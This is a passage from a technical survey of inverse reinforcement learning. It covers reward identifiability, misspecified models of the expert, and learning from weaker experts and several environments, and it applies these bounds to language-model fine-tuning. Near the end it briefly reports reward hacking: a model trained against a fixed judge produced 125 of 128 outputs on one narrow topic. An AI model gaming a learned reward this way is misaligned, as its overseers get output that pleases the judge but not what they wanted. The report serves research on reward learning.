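A wrong temperature does little harm by itself. Choices depend only on Q/β, so a learner who assumes β = 1 when the true value is 0.1 recovers a reward ten times too large, which still ranks policies in the same order. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a wrong temperature is similarly harmless for the closely related Boltzmann-rational expert, who applies the exponential formula to ordinary Q-values. Villin and colleagues show that such an expert's loss in value, compared with an expert at the assumed temperature, grows quadratically with the mismatch.

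This tolerance requires the temperature to be the same in every state. An expert might be careful in one state, where β = 0.1 and the gap is 0.2, and hurried in another, where β = 0.4 and the gap is 0.8. The expert goes right 88 per cent of the time in both states, so a learner that assumes one temperature will treat the two preferences as equally strong and may sacrifice the more important one.

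Errors about the discount factor are more serious, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that neither noisy model tolerates any. Shaping terms cancel over time only under the expert's own discount factor. A small error in the factor can leave a large false reward because these terms can be arbitrarily large. The noisy models are still safer than assuming a perfect expert. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the always-optimal model tolerates no misspecification, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates many kinds, and the entropy-regularised model is somewhere in between.

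Demonstrations may not show that the model of the expert is wrong. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward, so an unrestricted reward class can always fit the expert perfectly. If there are only a few features and the fit is poor, the KL divergence stops shrinking. The bounds of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour still hold in that case, but the estimate converges to the best-fitting reward, which may not be the expert's. For example, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming simulated short-sighted people were Boltzmann-rational could lead to poor inferences about their preferences.

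The noisy model cannot represent an expert who never errs. If all the demonstrations go right, both losses keep falling as x grows, so the estimate is the largest value the user allows. The demonstrations then support only the original inequality, that going right is at least as good as going left.

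## What imperfect experts and additional environments change

Demonstrations by weaker experts can bound how much worse the avoided actions are, which we can't do even with complete knowledge of an optimal expert's behavior. Demonstrations in another environment can show whether an expert likes an action itself or its results. Both kinds of information require additional samples.

### A ceiling on the cost of mistakes

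*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that observes one optimal expert and several weaker ones. A racing team, for example, can watch its test drivers and trainees as well as its professionals. Each weaker expert's total value is below the optimal expert's by at most a known amount, ξ.

A weaker expert loses value equal to the expected sum of the shortfalls of its actions. This sum cannot exceed the limit ξ from any starting state, so each starting state gives a linear inequality on the shortfalls in the explicit form of a feasible reward.

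Suppose a novice in the two-room house always goes left and loses at most 0.25 by doing so. The shortfall of left must then lie between 0 and 0.25. This rules out the earlier reward in which the expert dislikes the upper room but likes going right, because it gives left a shortfall of 0.3. The reward of 1 upstairs and −1 downstairs, which gives left a shortfall of 0.2, and the zero reward both remain possible.

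A novice adds little information if it rarely acts differently from the expert, and none if it never does. If the novice goes left only one time in ten, its loss is a tenth of the shortfall, so the ceiling on the shortfall rises to 2.5. Rewards between −1 and 1 give left a shortfall of at most 2.2, so this ceiling rules none of them out. Weaker experts also don't constrain the values V_h beyond the limits set by the reward's range.

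### What the ceiling costs to measure

Poiani and colleagues use a discount factor, so H again stands for 1/(1 − γ). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε limits the error in any single entry. One query to the generative model returns a next state and an action from every expert. Some problems then require on the order of

H²SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε²

queries, as with a single expert and transitions that do not vary with the step. Other problems require on the order of

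(ξ/π_min)² · S log(1/δ)/(π_min ε²),

where ξ is the largest of the limits and π_min is the smallest probability with which a weaker expert plays any of its actions. This second bound applies when ξ is below π_min.

The house example shows where the second formula comes from. If the novice goes left with probability q, the ceiling on the shortfall is ξ/q, so the learner has to estimate q. If q is 0.1 and ξ is 0.02, the ceiling is 0.2. After 100 observations, the estimate of q is typically off by 0.03, and an estimate of 0.13 would lower the estimated ceiling to about 0.15. In general, n observations give a relative error of about 1/√(qn) when q is small. Reducing the error in the ceiling to ε therefore takes about (ξ/q)²/(qε²) observations in each state.

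For S = 100, A = 10, H = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the single-expert formula gives about 4 × 10⁹ queries, ignoring constants. With π_min = 0.01 and ξ = 0.005, the formula for weaker experts gives only about 1.2 million, and it would exceed the first only if π_min were below about three in a million. But these query counts don't show how much expert time is needed, because each query also returns an action from every expert. Poiani and colleagues note that the second formula also limits how many samples the learner needs from each weaker expert. In this example that is over a million actions, whereas 100 are enough to identify the policy of an optimal expert who never randomises.

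Uniform sampling matches the larger of the two lower bounds, up to constants and logarithms, if ξ is at most π_min for every weaker expert. This condition is strict, because a trainee who makes some choice one time in a hundred may lose at most 0.01 in value, when total value can be as high as 20. For weaker experts who don't meet the condition, the upper bound exceeds the single-expert lower bound by a factor of up to H², or 400 here. Poiani and colleagues do not know whether a better algorithm, a better analysis or a higher lower bound would close this gap.

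### Doing without an optimal expert

Kim and colleagues drop the assumption of an optimal expert and keep only the limits on how far each demonstrator can fall short of the best policy. A reward is feasible if, under that reward, every demonstrator stays within its declared limit. Declaring too small a limit can exclude the true reward.

In their theory, the entries of a reward are nonnegative and add up to 1, and value is the average reward per step. A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set of feasible rewards if its limit is below α/n, where α is the share of its time spent on state–action pairs not shown before and n is the number of pairs already shown. Suppose n is 100 and α is 0.2. A reward of 0.01 for each of the 100 familiar pairs is feasible at first, because every earlier demonstrator earns the maximum at every step. The new demonstrator earns 0.01 on 80 per cent of its steps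 and nothing on the rest, so its average is 0.002 below the maximum, and any limit below 0.002 excludes this reward.

Kim and colleagues measure success by the most that a truly optimal policy could lose under any reward left in the set. This loss is small if some demonstrator, or some average of demonstrators, has visit frequencies close to the optimal ones and a small limit on its own loss. A second theorem doesn't need any demonstrator to be close to optimal. It assumes instead that the demonstrators' limits rule out every seriously wrong reward, which nobody can check without knowing the optimal policy. For example, suppose a demonstrator may lose at most 0.05, and a candidate reward puts the optimal policy 0.048 ahead of that demonstrator but 0.005 behind some other policy. The demonstrator is then 0.053 behind that other policy, so this reward is ruled out.

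These theorems assume that the demonstrators' visit frequencies are known, so they give no number of demonstrations to compare with the bounds of Poiani and colleagues. Those bounds require an optimal expert but account for the data needed to make the estimates.

### Watching the same expert in a second house

Let x be how much more the expert likes going right than going left, and y how much more they like the upper room than the lower one. In the original house, going right is worth x + 0.1y more than going left. As before, if a noisy expert with β = 0.1 goes right 88 per cent of the time, we can infer that x + 0.1y = 0.2, but not x or y separately.

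Suppose the expert also acts in a second house, where going left leads upstairs with probability 0.7 and going right still leads upstairs with probability 0.6. Going right is now worth x − 0.1y more than going left. An expert who only enjoys going right (x = 0.2, y = 0) still goes right 88 per cent of the time, while one who cares only about the rooms (x = 0, y = 2) goes right 12 per cent of the time. How often the same expert goes right in each house gives two equations, which determine x and y.

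*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a general version for noisy experts with a known temperature and discount factor. For each of two environments, the same reward can be written in terms of that environment's unknown values V. Setting the two expressions equal eliminates the reward and leaves SA linear equations in 2S unknowns, or 1,000 equations in 200 unknowns for S = 100 and A = 10. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour.

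The environments can also be too similar. A house where left leads upstairs with probability 0.3 and right with 0.4 gives the first equation again. If the second house is almost a copy of the first, with right leading upstairs 61 per cent of the time instead of 60, the equations have a unique but unstable solution. With 100 demonstrations in each house, the standard error of y is about 4.5, compared with 0.22 for the pair in the example. Reaching the same precision would take more than 400 times as many demonstrations. Cao and colleagues warn that stability is often a key requirement in practice.

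Changing the expert's discount factor can serve the same purpose. An expert in the original house who gave the second step half as much weight would reveal x + 0.05y. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for identifying a reward from two experts who differ only in their discount factors.

If an always-optimal expert goes right in the first house and left in the second, we learn only that x lies between −0.1y and 0.1y, so y cannot be negative. This rules out the possibility that the expert dislikes the upper room, which the first house alone could not do, but the zero reward is still possible.

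### A learner that people correct

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) count how often a learner has to be corrected. A person has a hidden reward for each state, between −1 and 1, that stays the same in every task, and each task adds its own known reward. For example, a car may get a task reward for parking, while the hidden reward covers not blocking the neighbours' cars. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If its average reward per step is more than ε below the optimum, this counts as a mistake, and the person shows how often an optimal policy would visit each state.

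If the learner can design the tasks, it can find the hidden reward by binary search. In each state, one action stays put and the other leads to a reference state worth zero. The person stays if the sum of the hidden reward and the task reward is positive and leaves if it is negative. Each demonstration therefore halves the range of possible values in every state at once, and seven are enough for an accuracy of 0.01, however many states there are. But each demonstration must reveal the person's choice in every state, which a single trajectory would not do. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) had already shown that a logarithmic number of experiments is enough when the learner changes only the transitions. For a learner limited to a fixed list of environments, the paper shows that choosing greedily is within logarithmic factors of optimal.

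If the learner cannot choose the tasks, it keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at the centre. After a mistake, the person's policy beats the learner's by more than ε under the true reward, but not under the central one. This gives a cut through the centre that keeps the true reward, and the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half becomes the new set. With d = S − 1 unknown rewards, each mistake shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). Rewards within ε/2 of the truth always survive, so the process must stop after at most

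2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes. For 100 states and ε = 0.01, that is about 164,000, so a learner that faces fewer tasks than this gets no useful promise. The lower bound is of order d log(1/ε), or roughly 330 by the counting in its proof sketch.

Even with a limit on its mistakes, the learner may never identify the reward. If the same task keeps coming up, it can copy the first correction and learn nothing more. If the learner sees single trajectories instead of full visit frequencies, the upper bound on mistakes rises to order d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, because it has to average many corrections before each cut to the set of candidate rewards.

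### Choosing where the expert acts next

Villin and colleagues study a learner that, in each of n rounds, chooses an environment from a fixed list, collects m demonstrations there and refits the reward. The expert is noisy with a known temperature, and the reward is linear in d known features.

The learner chooses its next environment using the curvature of the loss, which measures how much information an environment provides about each direction of the reward. For each candidate, the learner divides this information by the total it has already collected in the same direction, and the largest ratio across all directions is the candidate's information gain. The learner picks the candidate with the highest gain, because a high gain means that it can still learn much from that environment and that its current reward may transfer badly there.

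Suppose the list contains nine copies of the original house and one of the second house. After one round in each house, the information gain is 1/9 for a copy and 1 for the second house. The learner therefore keeps choosing the second house until it has had nine rounds there, then divides its rounds equally between the two designs. Visiting every house in turn would give the second house only a tenth of the rounds.

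Calculating the gain requires a reasonable estimate of the reward, so the algorithm begins with a warm-up phase that does visit the environments in turn. Once the warm-up has produced a reliable estimate, the active phase begins. If the warm-up takes at most half of the rounds and m is not too large, the worst loss in any listed environment is at most of order

d* · d_U/(nm),

up to logarithms. Here d_U is the number of reward dimensions that the listed environments can reveal together, and d* is an effective dimension like the one for a single environment. The loss is in total value including the entropy bonus, which the expert's policy maximises exactly. Small errors in the policy therefore cost only in proportion to their square, and the bound shrinks as 1/(nm) instead of 1/√(nm).

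This formula does not include the number of environments, but the bound on the warm-up's length grows in proportion to that number. The bound also grows at least as fast as H⁴ and depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues gave the warm-up a third of the rounds in their experiments.

Choosing the next environment requires no extra RL solves, because the algorithm reuses the policies it computed while fitting the reward. Villin and colleagues calculate that an earlier environment-design method by Buening and colleagues needs on the order of k solves per listed environment to choose one in round k. With 100 environments, that is about 10,000 solves in round 100. Fitting the reward still takes a lot of computation with both methods, since every candidate reward needs an optimal policy in each environment used.

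The table gives the worst loss, in hundredths, over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. The learner trained on ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions. In one kind of training list, the environments all differed from one another by similar amounts, and in the other the amounts varied.

| Method | Even differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
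| Active choice after warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier environment design | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Active choice helps most when the differences are uneven. The theory does not fully explain this advantage, because its bound is better for active choice than for taking turns only when there are more environments than revealable dimensions, and ten environments of this size probably have more than ten. The version without a warm-up did best, although it has no guarantee. Cloning beat IRL when both learned from a single environment, so a reward inferred in one environment does not necessarily transfer better than a copied policy.

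In a test with 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. Active choice often picked mazes with no route to any goal. A noisy expert in such a maze moves at random, which reveals that all the reachable squares are worth the same.

### Using the reward somewhere new

Villin and colleagues' bound has an additional term for an environment outside the list, and more demonstrations cannot reduce it. The term covers the directions of the reward that matter in that environment but that no listed environment reveals. If every house on the list had the same difference of 0.1 between its two moves, the learner would never find out whether the expert cares about the rooms.

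Zhao and colleagues prove transfer guarantees for two algorithms, RLP, which learns from offline data, and RLE, which explores, when an always-optimal expert is observed in one environment. The number of episodes required is polynomial in the size of the problem and in a coefficient that measures how far the target environment departs from the source. They model this coefficient on one from offline reinforcement learning that compares what a policy visits with what the data cover.

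Their accuracy measure again compares rewards generated from the same A_h and V_h. The guarantee therefore limits the estimation error transferred with a reward to the new environment, but does not help the user choose the right reward.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead reduce the estimation error by solving the Bellman equations of the source and target environments together. This removes the first-order effect of errors made in the source. The usual approach estimates the reward in the source environment and then plans with it in the target. They prove finite-sample bounds and confirm the comparison with the usual approach in a simulator of sepsis treatment.

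### Averaging the rewards that remain

Without more information, the learner still has to choose a reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) chooses the policy with the smallest average loss over a bounded part of the feasible set. Because value is linear in the reward, this is the optimal policy for the average reward, or centroid, of that part.

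The centroid depends on how one bounds the set of rewards. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some expert policies over others before any data arrive. Lazzati and Metelli bound the values and the shortfalls instead, which gives every deterministic policy the same weight. The values are then as likely to be positive as negative, so the shaping terms average to zero, and the shortfalls of avoided actions all have the same average. After rescaling, the centroid for an always-optimal expert is therefore 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other action in a state the expert visits. In an unvisited state, any of the A actions could be the expert's, so the centroid is 1/A for each. For an entropy-regularised expert who visits every state, the centroid is ln π(a|s), the reward that needs no planning.

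Estimating the centroid requires no data other than expert demonstrations. For an expert who never randomises, ln(S/δ)/p demonstrations of at least S steps are enough to recover it exactly, where p is the smallest probability that a demonstration includes any particular state the expert can reach. With S = 100 and δ = p = 0.01, that is about 920 demonstrations. For the entropy-regularised expert, the bound is 16 ln²(4SA/δ)/(pε²π_min). With ten actions, ε = 0.1 and π_min = 0.01, the bound is 2.7 billion demonstrations, because the logarithm of a small probability is hard to estimate.

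Planning with the centroid tends to replay the expert's actions. It differs from cloning when the new environment leads to unfamiliar states, where a clone has no action to copy. With ten actions, a step in an unfamiliar state earns 0.1 and a replayed action earns 1, so the learner heads back to states where it can follow the expert. The second house has no unfamiliar states. If an always-optimal expert went right in the first house, the centroid still gives going right the higher value in the second. If that expert values the upper room at 1 and the lower one at −1, going right loses 0.2.

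## Applying the bounds to language models and human rewards

A language model is a policy because it chooses each token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) takes the state to be the prompt plus everything written after it, and the action to be the next token. The transition appends that token to the state. The expert is a human writer, and a demonstration is a prompt with the writer's response. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual way to train on such responses, maximizes the probability of the writer's tokens, so it is log-loss cloning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that IRL also requires the policy to be optimal for some reward. This requirement brings back the inner RL problem.

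The number of actions A is the size of the vocabulary, and S is the number of different texts the writer could have produced so far. Take a single prompt, a modest vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a response of 20 tokens, about one sentence. Then

S = 1 + A + A² + … + A¹⁹ ≈ 10⁷⁶,

and there are 10⁸⁰ complete responses. Identifying the policy of a writer who never varies, at one query per state, would take 10⁷⁶ questions. Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, prove that with N recorded trajectories the expert is optimal to within an error of order √(SA/N) under every reward in their estimated set. For an error of 0.1, that is about 10⁸² trajectories.

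The counting argument for cloning does no better. At any step, the chance that the writer has reached a text missing from all N demonstrations is at most the number of possible texts at that step divided by eN. With a billion demonstrations, this chance is at most 4 per cent at the third token. At the fourth token there are 10¹² possible texts and the formula gives 368, which is useless as a bound because a probability cannot exceed 1. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish that nobody would write, but S includes them, so they still loosen any bound that depends on S.

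The mapping also limits what demonstrations can reveal about the reward for individual tokens. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each complete text, so two rewards that give every complete text the same total differ only by potential shaping. Both explain the writer's choices equally well, even if one rewards the first token of a good answer and the other rewards the last.

### A known environment with a hard search

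In text generation, appending a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so the learner has no transition probabilities to estimate. The S² in the lower bound for the feasible set came from hidden patterns in those probabilities, and text generation has no such patterns. Deterministic transitions are also the favourable case for the fast rates of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. Restoring an earlier state is easy too, because anyone can give the model the first half of a demonstration and let it continue.

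A learner that knows every transition and can score any text still has to find one that scores well among 10⁸⁰ possible texts. These texts form the same kind of tree as the one in the lower bound for the imitation game.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the cost of this search from the cost of data. Their learner starts from a pre-trained base model and maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from that model. If the reward is linear in d known features, an existing algorithm needs only on the order of d²/ε² reward evaluations, however poor the base model is. Computation, which they count in samples drawn from the model, is another matter. Some problems require at least on the order of

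min(C, exp(R/β))

samples, where R is the largest reward and β the weight of the penalty. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the best policy and its probability under the base model. Suppose a correct proof is worth 1, anything else is worth 0, and the base model finds the proof once in a million attempts. With β = 0.072, the best policy writes it half the time, so C is about 500,000 and the learner needs at least that order of samples. An IRL learner has its candidate reward in hand and can evaluate it without asking anyone, but it still has to come across the texts that score well.

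Restarting from partial texts can help here. Under further assumptions, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi replace the coverage of whole responses with the coverage of single tokens. If the base model picks each of 20 correct tokens half the time, it writes the whole sequence about once in a million attempts, but the coverage ratio for each token is only two.

Knowing the transitions helps imitation less in language models than in other environments. MIMIC-MD, the algorithm of Rajaraman and colleagues, needed fewer demonstrations because it could steer back to familiar states, but in a text no later token can erase an earlier one. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) give this as the reason that having a model learn from its own outputs added little accuracy in their tests. Models that reason in writing before they answer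 can partly avoid this problem, because they can notice and correct a mistake as long as only the final answer counts.

An agent that runs commands or deals with customers is different because its next state includes a reply that it did not write. It has to estimate how likely each reply is, but demonstrations only contain replies to what the expert said. A developer can reset a sandboxed computer but can't unsend an email or make a customer forget a rude answer. For such agents, exploration is difficult again, and mistakes made while learning do real damage. Luck also affects the learned reward again. If the customers in a small dataset happened to be in a good mood, then under the min-max loss their mood counts as evidence of what the expert wanted.

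### Learned rewards against supervised fine-tuning

The 2024 study by Wulfmeier and colleagues used T5 and PaLM2 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. Its main method, which needs no sampling from the model, adds a penalty to the SFT loss that ties each token's probability to a change in estimated value. Accuracy rose slightly and the outputs became more varied. In a version that used some sampling, the learned reward had a rank correlation of up to 0.65 with standard quality scores for summaries, but only 0.17 with correctness on maths problems.

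Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then rewarded every token by how much its log-probability had risen between the halfway point of fine-tuning and the end. Further training on this reward produced answers that a GPT-4o judge preferred to the fine-tuned model's in 55 to 67 per cent of comparisons. The log-probability alone is the compatible reward that any clone provides. The clone is already the best noisy policy for that reward, so in theory further training on it gains nothing. Consistent with this, training on the log-probability without subtracting the halfway model's gave a win rate of only 40 to 51 per cent. Log-probabilities are never positive, so this reward also favours short answers.

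Three other projects train a judge and a model against each other, as GAIL does. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses only the experts' answers. Its judge compares an expert's answer with the model's and either identifies which is which or declares a tie. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) also uses only answers, but its judge is a separate model, which can be much larger than the model being trained.

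The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for poetry, where it gives how often a GPT-5 judge preferred the model's poem to the expert's. The last column gives results, where available, for training with a program that checks answers exactly.

| Study and task | Learned reward | SFT | Exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, reaching 24 from four numbers, 1.5B model | 54.4 | 40.7 | 57.7 |
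| Cai and colleagues, general mathematics, 7B model | 57.5 | 42.3 | 66.2 |
| Cai and colleagues, poetry, 7B model | 25.0 | 5.9 | – |
| Fanconi and colleagues, school maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 85.8 | 70.1 | – |
| Fanconi and colleagues, mixed exam questions, Llama3.1-8B | 43.3 | 47.2 | – |
| Bou and colleagues, four-digit multiplication | 94.9 | 0.5 | 93.8 |
| Bou and colleagues, arithmetic puzzles in code | 87.8 | 44.9 | 85.8 |
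| Bou and colleagues, chemical formulas | 81.6 | 94.5 | 67.9 |

Incomplete demonstrations explain the most lopsided results, but the theory covers only complete ones. A demonstration that contains only the answer omits most of the expert's actions, so SFT teaches the model to state a product without doing the multiplication, and accuracy is half a per cent. Training properly on the answer's likelihood would require adding up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that might lead to it, which Cai and colleagues point out is impractical. Training with a judge of answers leaves the model free to find its own reasoning. SFT does better in the chemistry task, where Bou and colleagues suspect that written reasoning matters less.

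Fanconi and colleagues give SFT the full reasoning, which makes theirs the fairer test of IRL against cloning. The learned reward beat SFT in seven of nine pairings of model and dataset, but the confidence intervals don't overlap only in the three pairings on school maths. These counts also use the best of three versions of the reward, chosen on the test results. The judge's training labels depend on whether the model's answer matches the expert's, which is the same check an exact checker would make for a maths problem with one numerical answer and a correct demonstration.

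All these methods use more computation so that they need fewer human labels. On the smallest T5 model, Wulfmeier and colleagues measured 189 milliseconds for an SFT update and another 443 milliseconds for generating a batch of text. Bou and colleagues trained for longer with their judge than with the exact checker, and needed a judge with 32 billion parameters to match the checker on the code puzzles. With a judge of 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy was 71.8 per cent.

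The results measure the quality of the policy, which can be good even when the learned reward is not. In the school maths tests, rewards for every token were so unstable that one model's accuracy fell to 38.4 per cent. On the exam questions, the learned reward sometimes rose while accuracy did not. If a model ever matched its references perfectly, the best judge would give every answer a probability of one half. The reward would then be constant, and every policy would be optimal under it. Using a judge that has stopped learning is no safer. When Bou and colleagues trained a model to score well with a fixed judge of biomedical abstracts, 125 of 128 outputs were about microplastics and Pacific oysters.

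### When the model of the writer is wrong

Suppose a writer values an answer 0.2 more if it includes a check of the calculation. A noisy expert with these values and a temperature of 0.1 would include the check 88 per cent of the time. But this writer forgets about checking in half of all answers, so only 44 per cent include a check. A learner that assumes noisy optimality estimates the value of a check as 0.1 × ln(0.44/0.56), or −0.024, which wrongly implies that the writer slightly dislikes checks.

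More demonstrations make this worse. After 100 demonstrations, the standard error is 0.020, which is too large for the learner to determine the sign. After 10,000, it is 0.002, and the learner assigns high confidence to the wrong answer. The mistake also grows with the true value of the check. If the check were worth 0.5, the inferred value would still be about zero.

A learner told that the writer forgets half the time could correct for the forgetting. It can't infer the forgetting from the demonstrations, because a writer who never forgets and slightly dislikes checks would produce the same 44 per cent. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Behaviour alone does not determine both what people want and how they go wrong in pursuing it, even if the learner prefers simple explanations.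 Someone who always picks the best action under a reward r behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst under −r, and the two descriptions are about equally short.

The learner therefore has to assume something about human error, and the damage depends on how the assumption fails. The noisy models tolerate some errors, such as a wrong temperature. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) therefore goes too far when it cites Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, as showing that a wrong model of behaviour almost always produces a wrong reward. Villin and colleagues show that if the expert behaves like a noisy optimiser of a slightly mistaken reward, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert's own mistaken one would, apart from the usual estimation error. This guarantee does not cover the forgetful writer when much is at stake,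 because the reward that fits the behaviour is then far from the true one.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* distinguishes such behavioural errors from statistical errors, which occur when the chosen class of functions can't represent the expert's policy. A larger network can fix only the statistical errors.

Later work models particular kinds of error. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains seemingly irrational choices by imperfect memory and infers the memory process along with the behaviour. It assumes that the learner knows the environment's dynamics, and it expresses doubt that its memory model is rich enough for sophisticated people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning. Earlier models of human error take the policy as fixed, so they give a writer's choices in the first week on the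 job the same weight as those in the tenth year.

A doctor's sensible decision can look like a mistake when the record omits an examination it was based on. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. A clinician could then judge whether that change is plausible, which the demonstrations alone can't establish.

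*Supervised Reward Inference* learns the link between behaviour and reward from examples instead of assuming it. This avoids the impossibility result by using outside information, because somebody must already know the rewards behind the training examples.

### What comparisons add

A writer who forgets to check a calculation may still see the value of a check when comparing two finished answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is based on such comparisons, in which people say which of two responses they prefer. Comparisons can also cover responses that an expert would never write. If a model produces two bad answers, its training needs to reflect which is worse, and demonstrations by an always-optimal writer don't show this.

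However, each comparison conveys at most one bit of information. In the example with a 10,000-token vocabulary, a 20-token demonstration picks out one of 10⁸⁰ texts, so it can convey up to 266 bits. Even if every comparison halved the remaining candidates, finding ten unknown reward weights to within a hundredth of their range would take about 66 comparisons. If the reward has no structure, learning a separate value for each of the 10⁸⁰ texts is hopeless from either comparisons or demonstrations.

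Learning from comparisons also requires a model of human error. The standard model is the exponential formula for a noisy expert choosing between two actions. If a rater favours long answers regardless of content, the reward estimated with this formula will be biased. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that preference data became popular because people can produce it at scale, but that it has problems such as noise, ambiguity, high cost and privacy concerns over what annotators see. It suggests that demonstrations can be more informative in personal or open-ended tasks.

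Kim, Zhang and colleagues combine demonstrations with comparisons between trajectories. They turn each comparison into a linear constraint that the preferred trajectory should have the higher total reward, and add it to the constraints from demonstrations. The added constraints help exclude the zero reward, which gives every trajectory the same total. Their method does not assume a particular formula for how evaluators choose, and they construct an example where it finds the best policy but the usual likelihood method picks the wrong one.

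### How much the worst cases matter

The bounds can be read as a proof that reward inference at this scale needs either structure, such as the linear features that remove S from the bounds for linear MDPs, or another kind of feedback. If any reward on 10⁸⁰ texts is possible, no realistic dataset narrows the choice enough. The case of the forgetful writer strengthens this reading, because even infinite data is not enough there without an assumption about people.

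The other reading is that worst-case bounds are a poor guide to practice. The hard environments in the proofs hide one unusual action among thousands of identical ones, or put the only reward at a random leaf of a tree, and human writing resembles neither. Even the bounds without S are far from realistic for large models. A model with 4 billion parameters of 16 bits each belongs to a class of at most 2^(6.4 × 10¹⁰) policies. With total reward scaled to at most 1, the guarantee for log-loss cloning by Foster, Block and Misra then requires about 3.5 trillion demonstrations to limit the loss in value to 0.1, even if the writer always gives the same response to the same prompt. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model of that size on 100,000 demonstrations. Nobody has measured how much value their model loses relative to human writers, so the comparison does not test the theorem, but the formula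 is impractical for planning a dataset.

The second reading is right about the numbers, but the experiments do not refute the first. Pre-training on a huge amount of text had already given every model tested a great deal of structure by teaching it which continuations make sense. The coverage result of Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi shows that the search becomes infeasible again when the base model almost never produces a good response. The gap between 10⁷⁶ and 100,000 is therefore due more to what pre-training supplies than to rewards being easy to infer.

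Most of the experiments also concern the easier goal, a good policy on familiar kinds of prompt. Fanconi and colleagues came closest to testing the reward itself. They used rewards learned on one dataset to choose among 16 answers to each question from another, and accuracy improved in all 12 tests, by up to 13 points. Those questions have correct answers, so the tests show that a learned reward can help identify sound reasoning in a new subject, but not that it matches what a person wants where people disagree or make systematic mistakes.
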